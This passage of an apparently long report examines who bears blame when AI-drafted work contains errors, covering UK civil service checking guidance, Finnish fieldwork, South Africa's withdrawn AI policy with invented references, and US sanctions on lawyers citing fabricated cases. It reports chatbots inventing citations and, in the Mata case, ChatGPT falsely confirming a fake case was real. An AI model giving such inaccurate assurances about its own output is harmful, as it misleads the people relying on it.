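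The Department for Business and Trade later evaluated its own Copilot pilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on that question. Time spent checking is only one of several reasons why faster drafting can fail to show up as higher productivity. An official might also spend the 26 minutes improving another document, which would be worthwhile but hard to measure.

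Government Communications says its own chatbot, Assist, has saved communicators thousands of hours, but this total, too, doesn't separate drafting from checking. The UK Government's *Accelerating AI adoption in the Civil Service*, a set of slides about a support programme, lists poor outputs "that need to be redone" among the results when officials try AI without proper support. A fair estimate would take the time AI saves on first drafts and subtract the time officials spend checking and redoing them, including the drafts they throw away.

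Savings targets make it more important to subtract checking time from the time AI saves. In March 2025 the British government told departments to cut their administration costs by 15% by the end of the decade. The target covers much more than AI, but a department that assumes AI will save each official 26 minutes a day, and cuts staff to match, removes the time officials would need to check the output.

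### An official warning about telling people to check

In June 2025 Government Communications, a team inside the British government, published *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, which draws on the experience of introducing Assist, a tool that more than 200 government organisations have used. Holly Marquez and Moira Nicolson, the behavioural scientists who wrote it, conclude that terms of use that make people promise "I will check my outputs before using them" are unlikely to work alone. They compare such terms with the "may contain nuts" warnings on food packets, which people with allergies often miss. Civil servants who accept responsibility in answer to Defra's question make a similar promise.

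Marquez and Nicolson don't think having a human review outputs is enough either. The reviewer needs relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge an output or the use of the tool. An official who lacks these and takes the blame alone would nearly fit the definition of a scapegoat.

The guidance uses invented employees to illustrate the risks. Nithya, an analyst, has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she knows little about. She has no time to compare an AI's answer with official sources, so she looks it over quickly for obvious errors and copies it into the briefing. Colleagues across the organisation then cite the wrong information. Nithya would probably agree that she should check, so another reminder would not help her.

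Sarah uses an AI tool to sift job applications. It gives each candidate a score and a short reason. Her employer requires managers to review the scores but makes the training optional. The reasons sound plausible, and Sarah assumes her employer wouldn't provide a tool that didn't work, so she reads the scores without checking them and leaves them all unchanged. Her employer's approval of the tool has made her think errors are less likely, and a government that energetically promotes a chatbot may have the same effect on its staff.

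Marco, the most prominent character, works for an employer that has automated all his easy tasks so that he can spend the whole day on complex ones. He enjoys this at first, but writing emails and entering data had given him a rest, and without them he and his colleagues become tired, stressed and less productive. His employer may not see the connection and may automate even more. Marco makes no mistake with an AI output, and his case is only indirectly relevant to checking. Comparing a plausible draft with its sources is also demanding, and people who do it all day without a break will probably do it worse. In October 2026 The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reported a similar warning in Australia, along with a call for agencies to consult workers about AI.

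Another invented character, Robert, runs a team with a shrinking budget. He cuts staff because he assumes that AI assistants will cover their work, which is the sort of decision a savings target encourages. The remaining employees have to manage the AI and do the work it can't, and they are afraid to tell him that it isn't working.

These stories are thought experiments, so they show how checking can fail but not how often it does. The Assist team based its wider list of risks partly on users' real prompts, surveys and interviews. It wrote down more than 100 possible risks, chose 33 to watch, and met every fortnight to discuss them. It also made training compulsory, unlike Sarah's employer. Marquez and Nicolson advise other teams to ask whether deadlines will prevent people from checking, and whether training and quality assurance will make a task slower overall. Staff still have to verify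 their outputs if their department chooses not to follow this advice.

### How users in Finland came to carry the burden

Marta Choroszewicz, a senior researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, studied officials and their tools through two and a half years of ethnographic fieldwork on AI projects in two Finnish organisations. She examined three cases of generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work, broadly similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and identified five mechanisms by which the people testing them became moral crumple zones.

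The first is the assumption that a human will oversee the output and be liable for it. If everyone on a project takes this for granted, nobody has to check whether the human can oversee it. The British Playbook at least requires people who validate high-risk outputs to be able to spot problems and intervene.

The immaturity of the tools also shifts responsibility to users. Their promoters marketed them to staff as "sparring buddies". Nobody expects a sparring partner to be right all the time, so the label makes errors seem normal and leaves the user to correct them. A supplier would be easier to hold responsible for errors if it had promised accurate answers.

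Organisations also left staff to find out by trial and error what a tool did well, so some of their early mistakes were in effect tests of the product. In Australia, Gorman presented this as an advantage when he described AI as a technology "you can ask to train you". Asking a chatbot works for learning to write a prompt, but users cannot rely on it to identify its own errors.

The fourth mechanism is that users could see little of how the tools were developed. Choroszewicz describes several kinds of opacity, which affected what testers could know about a tool, how they interpreted its output and how the tool operated. For example, an official who doesn't know which documents a tool has searched can't tell whether a rule is missing from the output because it doesn't exist or because the tool didn't search the document that contains it.

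Finally, the tools made persuasive errors, so users had to stay vigilant. In 2023 the British government warned officials that false information could appear at any point in a confident and convincing answer. The experiments on automation bias suggest that few people can stay that suspicious for long.

Choroszewicz argues that these arrangements tend to shield the tools from wider scrutiny. Suppose an official corrects ten errors in a draft without reporting them. Managers see only the good letter that results and may conclude that the tool works. If the official misses an eleventh error, they think the official was careless. The Playbook's requirement that users be able to report problems could prevent this, but only if officials have time to report them and someone acts on the reports.

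In *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, a related study of a decision support tool, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) found that weak tools can survive for a long time. They describe public organisations across Europe experimenting quickly under political pressure and a shared belief that innovation must be fast. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail*, generative AI projects often continue even when the tools don't work well, because people have compelling justifications for them. Users may therefore be catching the tools' errors for years.

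The fieldwork covers two organisations and early tools, so it can show how users become burdened but not how common this is in other governments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the problem of immature tools but also gives people less reason to check. Choroszewicz calls for ways to hold more people than just users accountable, including those who shape the tools and decide how staff will use them.

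### What citizens gain from a named official

Defenders of personal responsibility focus on the citizen's interests rather than the employee's. Gorman argued that Australians expect fair decisions and someone who is accountable for them, and that "the buck stops with each of us". His audience would have remembered robodebt, an automated scheme in which the Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. A person who receives a letter claiming such a debt needs an official who can look at the case, explain the decision and correct it, and would have nobody to argue with if officials could blame a chatbot.

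Personal answerability, which Schmitz and Bryson defend too, also gives an official a reason to resist a manager who wants a doubtful decision sent out by the end of the day. If only the department were answerable, the official might find it easier to comply.

This is a good argument for keeping a human decision-maker, but not for making the official who typed the prompt bear the consequences of every error. A citizen who loses a benefit because of a false AI summary needs the decision reversed and perhaps compensation. The department can provide both, whether or not it disciplines anyone. The Playbook's requirement for clear ways to challenge AI-assisted decisions may therefore protect that citizen more than a warning to staff would. Robodebt was government policy, and more careful checking by staff handling individual cases would not have made it lawful.

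Schmitz and Bryson accept blaming individuals only for outputs that a human can verify. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* goes further and states that the people responsible for a service should be able to understand AI outputs, challenge them and override them where necessary. An official with those powers can stop a wrong letter before it reaches the citizen, and Gorman's argument depends on that protection.

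## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and the suspended officials

In late April and early May 2026, two South African government departments suspended officials over invented sources in policy documents. Cabinet had already approved both documents, and journalists found the false references in each before the government did. Any of the many people who had handled each document could have looked up the references.

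### From approval to withdrawal

The first document was a draft national AI policy from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies. It proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, says the policy would probably also have required organisations to make a designated person or body accountable for their AI systems.

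Cabinet approved the draft for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews. The department published it on 10 April in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and gave the public until 10 June to respond.

The draft lasted 16 days. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the draft. The next day, News24 reported that the reference list contained fictitious sources. At least six of the 67 references (about 9%) were false. DLA Piper puts the share at 10% or more, perhaps because it counts only academic sources. TechCentral reported that the false entries named real journals and listed authors who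 had never written on the topics in question. A reader who recognised the journal would therefore have had no reason to be suspicious without searching for the article.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". That covered the draft's writers and the department staff who were supposed to check it, but not anyone who approved it afterwards, including Malatsi.

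Malatsi asked the department's most senior official, director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, to investigate. By 1 May she had placed two unnamed officials on precautionary suspension (Moyo, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, 2026). On 5 June the government announced that Cabinet had approved the policy's withdrawal (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a notice in the Gazette of 12 June made it formal.

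### How the false references got in

Parliament's communications committee questioned Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani on 26 May. According to Moonstone's account of the hearing, Jordan-Dyani said the suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy, which nobody had disclosed during drafting. But she traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still going on.

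If ChatGPT invented the references, the officials failed to check an AI output. If the references were already in the Chilean document, the officials may have copied the false sources from there, and a rule about AI output might not have prompted them to check. Searching for each article would have exposed the problem in either case.

Malatsi was more troubled by the lack of disclosure than by the use of ChatGPT, and the department told MPs that using AI was not misconduct in itself. Disclosure would have helped, though perhaps less than he suggested, because a note that ChatGPT had edited the text might have led reviewers to check the wording but not the reference list.

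The officials may also have had no instructions about AI. An MP asked at the hearing what the department's guidelines were, and The Citizen (2026) reported that the department had by then imposed a Responsible AI Use Policy on its staff. Even without an AI rule, though, officials writing a national policy would probably have known that its sources should exist.

### Who could have caught the error

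Looking up all 67 references would have taken about three hours and twenty minutes, at the three minutes each allowed for the consultant's citations in the earlier example. If exactly six references were false, a spot check of ten chosen at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 20, which takes an hour, would have raised the chance to 89%.

The draft policy was written, reviewed internally and approved before the Gazette published it. The table shows what the people involved at each stage could have done and what is known to have happened to them.

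| Stage | What could have caught the error | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | Looking up every reference and disclosing the use of ChatGPT | Two officials suspended, though the department has not published their roles |
| Internal review | Looking up the references, or asking the drafters for copies of the sources | None, unless one of the two suspended officials worked on the review |
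| Director-general | Requiring proof of a check before the draft left the department | None announced |
| Minister and his office | Asking for the same proof, or looking up a sample | Public criticism and questions from Parliament |
| Cabinet | Refusing to approve a draft without a record of checking | None announced |
| Publication in the Gazette | A last look at the references by the department | None announced |
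| Public comment | Looking up the references, as News24 did | Not applicable |

News24 did not need the department's files to find the false references, and everyone who received the full draft before publication had the same reference list.

Malatsi told the committee that his office had seen no sign of undeclared AI use and no warning that some references were unverified. He also admitted that nobody in his office had verified the references one by one, which ITWeb quotes him as calling "the oversight from my end". *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September he said his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, so his office had evidently read the policy closely. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a fuller account of the failure that he gave the same month.

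Cabinet ministers can't reasonably be expected to search journal websites themselves, and each of them probably assumed that someone more junior had done it. But a minister can require staff to do the search and ask to see the result. Malatsi conceded as much when he told MPs that the department had no system for verifying documents if staff failed to disclose AI use. He called the failure both "a systems challenge" and a "people challenge", but the suspensions addressed only the second.

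### The Home Affairs white paper

Four days after Malatsi withdrew his draft, the Department of Home Affairs announced that it had a similar problem. Its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, a statement of the government's plans for reform, listed 148 references. News24 could not verify or trace 102 of them (69%), according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). If all 102 were invented, a person who spent six minutes looking up two references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one false reference.

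The department's statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, does not say who detected the apparent hallucinations. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that News24 had alerted the department.

Home Affairs suspended a chief director in the responsible unit on 30 April and said that on the following Monday it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. A chief director ranks above a director, so at least one of the two was a manager. The department also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and one to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. The communications department had kept its investigation internal, so its director-general was in charge of investigating a failure of her own department's procedures.

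The communications department withdrew its whole policy over at least six false references, while Home Affairs removed the reference list from its white paper and kept the text. Its initial review had found that the text never cited the references, and that somebody seemed to have generated the list and attached it afterwards, so no claim in the white paper depended on an invented article. That is a fair reason for keeping the text, but it also suggests the list was there mainly to make the proposals look well researched.

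### New checks and a late redraft

Home Affairs promised to build AI checks and declarations into its approval process. By early December 2026, it had apparently not published the law firm's findings or any evidence that the new checks were in use. The review of old documents could be valuable because it would show how many false references got through before anyone was looking for them.

The communications department went further in changing its procedures, at least on paper. ITWeb (2026) reported that by June it was enforcing its new AI-use policy. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that she wanted stronger verification as well as disclosure. This is sensible, since a declaration is only a promise, and Marquez and Nicolson advised the British government that promises to check are unlikely to work on their own.

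Malatsi also appointed seven outside experts to examine the redraft, including its evidence and references. They are unpaid advisers, and the department's own staff will still write the policy. When MPs asked whether the department had the ability to lead on AI policy by itself, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

The redraft will be the first public test of these changes, and it is late. In May the department planned to publish it for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by October the plan was to take it to Cabinet by March 2027 and consult the public only after that. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November the officials redrafting the policy told the parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief MPs on it.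 A few hours of checking could have prevented a delay of about a year. The department also had no supplier to ask for a refund, unlike governments that have recovered money from consultants for faulty reports.

### Were the officials scapegoats?

MPs at the May hearing worried that the two communications officials were taking the blame for the department's lack of oversight. Jordan-Dyani rejected this, saying that the department did not want a punitive process and that a precautionary suspension was not a finding of guilt. She expected the process to finish within 60 days, which would have been late July. The department had published no outcome by early December, so the public still doesn't know what the officials did or whether they kept their jobs.

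There is a good case for holding the drafters responsible. Verifying references is part of writing a policy, and drafters are best placed to do it because they know where each source came from and which claim it is meant to support. They can also delete a doubtful reference without asking permission. Checking the references would have taken half a day in a much longer process. If reviewers have to assume that drafters may have made up their sources, every later stage becomes slower.

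On the facts so far, this argument is strong enough to show that the two officials do not meet the definition of a scapegoat. They had the information and, presumably, the authority to check the document, and nobody has reported that they lacked the time. This conclusion could change if the investigation showed, for instance, that a manager had demanded the finished document overnight or that someone else had added the references after the officials last saw it.

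The other half of the definition, that people who could have prevented the error face no consequence, comes closer to being true. Malatsi and his department accepted responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight", ITWeb reported, and he had to defend himself in Parliament. But he was still the minister in September, and nobody senior to the two officials is known to have been disciplined. Malebo Kobe, an MP and political opponent, argued that a minister whose signature was on such a document should have resigned, according to Inside Politic. That argument follows from the user-responsibility rule, which applies to whoever signs or sends an output as well as to whoever typed the prompt, and so would cover the minister if applied consistently. The department could suspend its employees, but only Parliament, the president or the voters could act against a minister.

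The Home Affairs director who helped draft the white paper is in much the same position as the communications officials. The chief director's case depends on when the reference list was added. If the list was already there when the document reached the chief director, six minutes of checking would probably have exposed it. If it was added after the chief director approved the text, the chief director had no list to check, and would be a scapegoat if those who did see it faced no consequences.

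## Fines and discipline for American lawyers who filed invented cases

The two South African departments had to investigate who had put false references into their documents. American federal courts rarely have to do this, because a lawyer signs each brief and is responsible for its contents. Since 2023, judges have applied this version of the user-responsibility rule to invented cases. Their decisions are public and can be counted, so American litigation is one of the better places to look for evidence that punishing users makes them check AI output.

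### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers civil cases in the federal trial courts. A lawyer who presents a signed document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its factual claims have support and its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real still breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

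The committee that rewrote the rule in 1983 noted that a reasonable inquiry "under the circumstances" could depend on how much time the signer had. But looking up a case usually takes only minutes, so a short deadline rarely helps a lawyer who has cited an invented one. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at the very least read the cases they rely on. *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the ruling.

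Lawyers also can't pass the duty to anybody else. The Supreme Court settled this in 1989 when it called the signer's responsibility personal and nondelegable in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*. A lawyer may have an assistant or software check the citations but still answers for the result, although the firm now usually shares the responsibility.

A judge who finds a violation can reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine or refer the lawyer to the state's disciplinary authorities. The judge can also strike the brief or make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees. The penalty must be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from similar conduct. In *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a federal court found that fines for AI-invented cases had typically ranged from $1,000 to $6,000.

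### How much checking the profession expects

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most states have adapted and enforce themselves. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion isn't directly binding, but courts and state bars cite it. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand the benefits and risks of an AI tool or consult somebody who does. They also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users and might disclose that information.

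According to Vaquill, the amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries of a few contracts with the originals, and found them accurate, does not have to reread every contract it summarises later. Using a chatbot to generate ideas requires even less checking. Before filing a document with a court, however, the lawyer must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors.

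The difference makes sense because one poor idea among twenty does little harm, while one invented case can discredit a whole brief. Testing a tool on a sample also has a weakness. Because of automation bias, a lawyer whose tool has passed may trust it with work the test didn't cover.

The opinion also allows lawyers who charge by the hour to bill for the time they spend reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours the tool saved them. They therefore lose nothing by checking thoroughly if the client will pay, while lawyers on a fixed fee save time by skipping the check.

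### From $5,000 to $110,000

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first well-known case. Two New York lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two stood by them and supplied the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The details are in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris.

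Three years later the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, imposed much heavier penalties. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for three appeals and double its court costs. Rule 11 does not apply to appeals, so the court relied on a rule against frivolous appeals and on its inherent power to punish bad faith.

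Whiting is an unusual case, and the court never established that the lawyers had used AI. When it ordered them to explain how they checked their citations and whether they had used AI to write the briefs, they replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Both lawyers had a record of dishonesty towards courts. A lower court had suspended Irion for five years while he was working on these appeals.

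The largest American penalty in Charlotin's database, as of October 2026, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, was representing Joanne Couvrette for free against two of her brothers. Three briefs on her side cited 15 cases that did not exist and contained eight fabricated quotations. The brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two invented cases in April 2025, and a month later Brigandi's side filed a brief with six more. He then deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims they had been cited to support, which Judge Mark Clarke called an attempted cover-up.

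Clarke set the fine at $15,500, using rates that Oregon's state appeals court had published nine days earlier: $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. He added $94,704 of the brothers' legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204. Timothy Murphy, the Oregon lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi's appearance, had to pay $14,206 of the legal fees. Clarke also permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims, partly because of unrebutted evidence that she had probably used the AI herself. She had been seeking $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

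Clarke did not think the price list was enough. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and one who knows the price of a fake case may decide to take the risk. The checking formula supports his view. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong. At that rate, if checking a citation takes $15 of a lawyer's time, a $500 fine makes checking worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is above about 46%. With the most accurate model in the experiment, a 2024 version of GPT-4o that got 1.23% wrong, checking would cost more than the expected fine even if courts caught every fake.

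Orders reported in autumn 2026 varied widely. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose conduct had already ended his client's case. The judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two.

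The heaviest penalties have risen about twentyfold since Mata, mostly because judges now add the other side's fees, but an ordinary penalty is still small. Vaquill found that only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 recorded a sum of money, and the median of those sums was $3,000. Some lawyers also pay late. Brigandi still owed his $15,500 fine in June 2026, six months after the order.

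Suspension can hurt a lawyer far more than a fine. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a court ordered one lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find them incompetent to practise. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five.

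Judges often set the penalty according to how a lawyer responds once the error is found. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that promptly admitted to two invented cases and chose its own remedies, which satisfied the judge. Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 cases and concluded that whether lawyers are candid or conceal the error often affects how severe the consequences are.

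Lighter penalties for lawyers who admit the error are a sensible way to get false cases out of the record quickly. They also mean that much of the punishment is for lying about the error, so a lawyer who never checks cases but always confesses may face a fairly small penalty.

### Why the lawyers had not checked

The lawyers in Mata told the court that they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. One of them, Steven Schwartz, said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had tried to check one of the decisions by asking the chatbot whether it was real. It answered yes, but it was not an independent source. Castel did not fully believe Schwartz, because his explanations of when and why he had asked the chatbot kept changing.

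Deadlines came up more directly in the Delaware case. The third lawyer was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the state who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors, and the judge spared him. Liu and colleagues cite three more cases, in New York, Kansas and New Mexico, in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking carefully.

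Murphy, the local counsel in Couvrette, told the court that he had glanced at the first brief three days after Brigandi filed it and had not reviewed the later ones. Months earlier he had emailed that Brigandi would handle everything. He later told a newspaper that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. Clarke accepted that local counsel don't normally have to verify a colleague's citations, but held that Murphy had chosen to exercise no oversight.

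The people who gave these accounts were trying to avoid punishment, and claims of overwork are hard to disprove. At three minutes each, looking up the 15 invented cases in Couvrette would have taken 45 minutes, spread over three months of briefs. Lawyers who run their own practices also decide how many clients to take. Most of them had the time and authority to prevent the error, so they don't meet the definition of a scapegoat. A junior lawyer whose firm sets the deadlines could meet it.

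Lack of access to sources is a better excuse than lack of time. American court opinions belong to the public, but Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 a query. CourtListener, a free alternative, lacks some cases, so failing to find a case there doesn't prove it is fake. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there observed that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists.

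### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025 in which lawyers or paralegals were at fault. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half (50.4%) were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

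Pfefferkorn points out that small practices are also very common in American law. Her study doesn't include their share of court filings, which she would need to tell whether they are more likely to file invented cases. Large firms may check more, since they can pay for databases and for junior staff to verify citations. They may also be better at correcting an error before a judge writes about it.

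She suggests that AI tools must seem like a godsend to overworked lawyers in small offices. She lists difficulties such as heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives and misplaced trust in colleagues, drawing on an article by the news site 404 Media that collected the explanations of lawyers caught using AI. These problems existed before AI, and they make lawyers more likely both to use a chatbot and to skip checking its output.

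Lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI research tools made for lawyers. In the cases in Charlotin's database, courts seldom identify the tool. When they do, it is most often ChatGPT, but Vaquill counted between 30 and 40 entries that name a product sold to lawyers.

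### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

Bush chose $15,000 partly because he thought earlier, smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", citing the continuous stream of new cases. Charlotin made a similar point to a reporter for Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), describing a single day on which ten cases came from ten courts.

By contrast, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because they would lose more by skipping the check. Its evidence is a court sanction and an order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. These show that penalties exist, but not how many lawyers check.

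Charlotin's data give the best available count. Vaquill downloaded them and found 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. People representing themselves account for another 885 entries over the whole period. The number for lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. At the current pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little more than twice the 2025 total.

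The worldwide total, which includes cases filed by people without lawyers, also seems to have stopped accelerating. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) noted 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December. Charlotin's own page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill recorded 2,184 for 10 October.

| Period | Cases added worldwide | Average per day |
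|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
| 17 May to 10 October 2026 | 729 | 5.0 |

The number of new decisions may have levelled off at about five a day, or Charlotin may be unable to catalogue them any faster. He describes the database as a work in progress. It covers only decisions that discuss the problem more than in passing, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

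Even a steep rise would not prove that penalties have failed, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts catch 10% of those. The database gains 20 entries. Two years later, lawyers file 200,000 such briefs, only 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts catch 30% of those. The database gains 300 entries, although each brief is a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.

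eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase. If it did, the site argues, people would also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers examine the briefs in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones, so better detection would mostly add recent cases. The argument also does nothing to rule out growth in the use of AI.

Some lawyers have not been deterred. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, including one whom courts criticized four times in 30 days, though he may have filed all four briefs before the first reprimand. Irion's suspension did not make him careful, and the first warning in Couvrette did not work either. However, a database of people who were caught leaves out any who read about Mata and started checking their citations.

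Uneven enforcement probably weakens the effect of these penalties. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a lawyer submitted false citations and quotations. One judge wanted a sanction like those the court had imposed in other recent cases, but the majority only criticized the lawyer.

A random sample of filings from each year would do much more to answer the question. Researchers could check every citation and calculate the share of briefs that contained an invented case, including those no judge had noticed. They would also have to find out which lawyers had used AI, perhaps through a confidential survey, and allow for changes in the tools, since better chatbots alone might explain a fall in fake citations.

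Researchers could test whether Oregon's fines work by comparing briefs filed in its appeals court before and after 3 December 2025, when the court adopted its list of fines, with briefs filed over the same period in a state without such a list. If the share with invented cases fell only in Oregon, that would be fairly good evidence that the fines had worked. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* reports an increasing number of filings with fabricated material but gives no rate.

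### Does checking use up the time AI saves?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that lawyers gain much less from AI than its promoters claim. He reasons that AI tools can't determine whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached it. Lawyers must not mislead a court, so they have to verify everything by hand. The more work AI does, the more they have to verify, and the net saving is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, and he has not timed lawyers at work.

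*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, mainly criticizes the lack of timings. It argues that lawyers have always verified the work of junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also points to software that can validate citations. A lawyer commenting on the article answered that ordinary research turns up real cases, whereas someone looking for an invented one may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist.

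Much depends on whether the lawyer would have read the cases anyway. Suppose a brief citing 15 cases takes 12 hours without AI, including five to read the cases. With AI, drafting takes one hour and reading still takes five, which saves six hours. If four of the cases turn out to be fake, and the lawyer spends an hour on each confirming that it is fake and finding a replacement, the saving falls to two hours. The paradox then nearly holds, but only because the tool was so unreliable.

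The Slaw article also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. Such a lawyer would have taken seven hours to write the same brief without AI, but needs ten with AI and a proper check. AI saves this lawyer time only if they still don't read the cases, which is much riskier when a chatbot has chosen them.

Automatic checking could recover some of the lost time. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems with access to legal databases could find errors planted in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors overall, and nearly all the systems found more than 80% of the invented cases. The systems were much worse at finding wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit them. GPT-5 found only 83% of the passages that misstated what a real case had decided.

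About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, and a lawyer has to investigate each one. The proportion would probably be higher in practice, because half of the brief excerpts had planted errors, far more than most real briefs contain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's own software, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors. Newer models have since replaced both and would probably do better, though they would still need access to the missing cases and page numbers.

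In the example with four fake cases, software that identified them immediately might save two of the four extra hours, but not the five hours of reading. In Whiting, Bush endorsed a California court's standard that no filing should contain a citation the lawyer has not personally "read and verified". A lawyer who relies on the software alone does not meet that standard.

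## How courts treat law firms, supervisors and opposing lawyers

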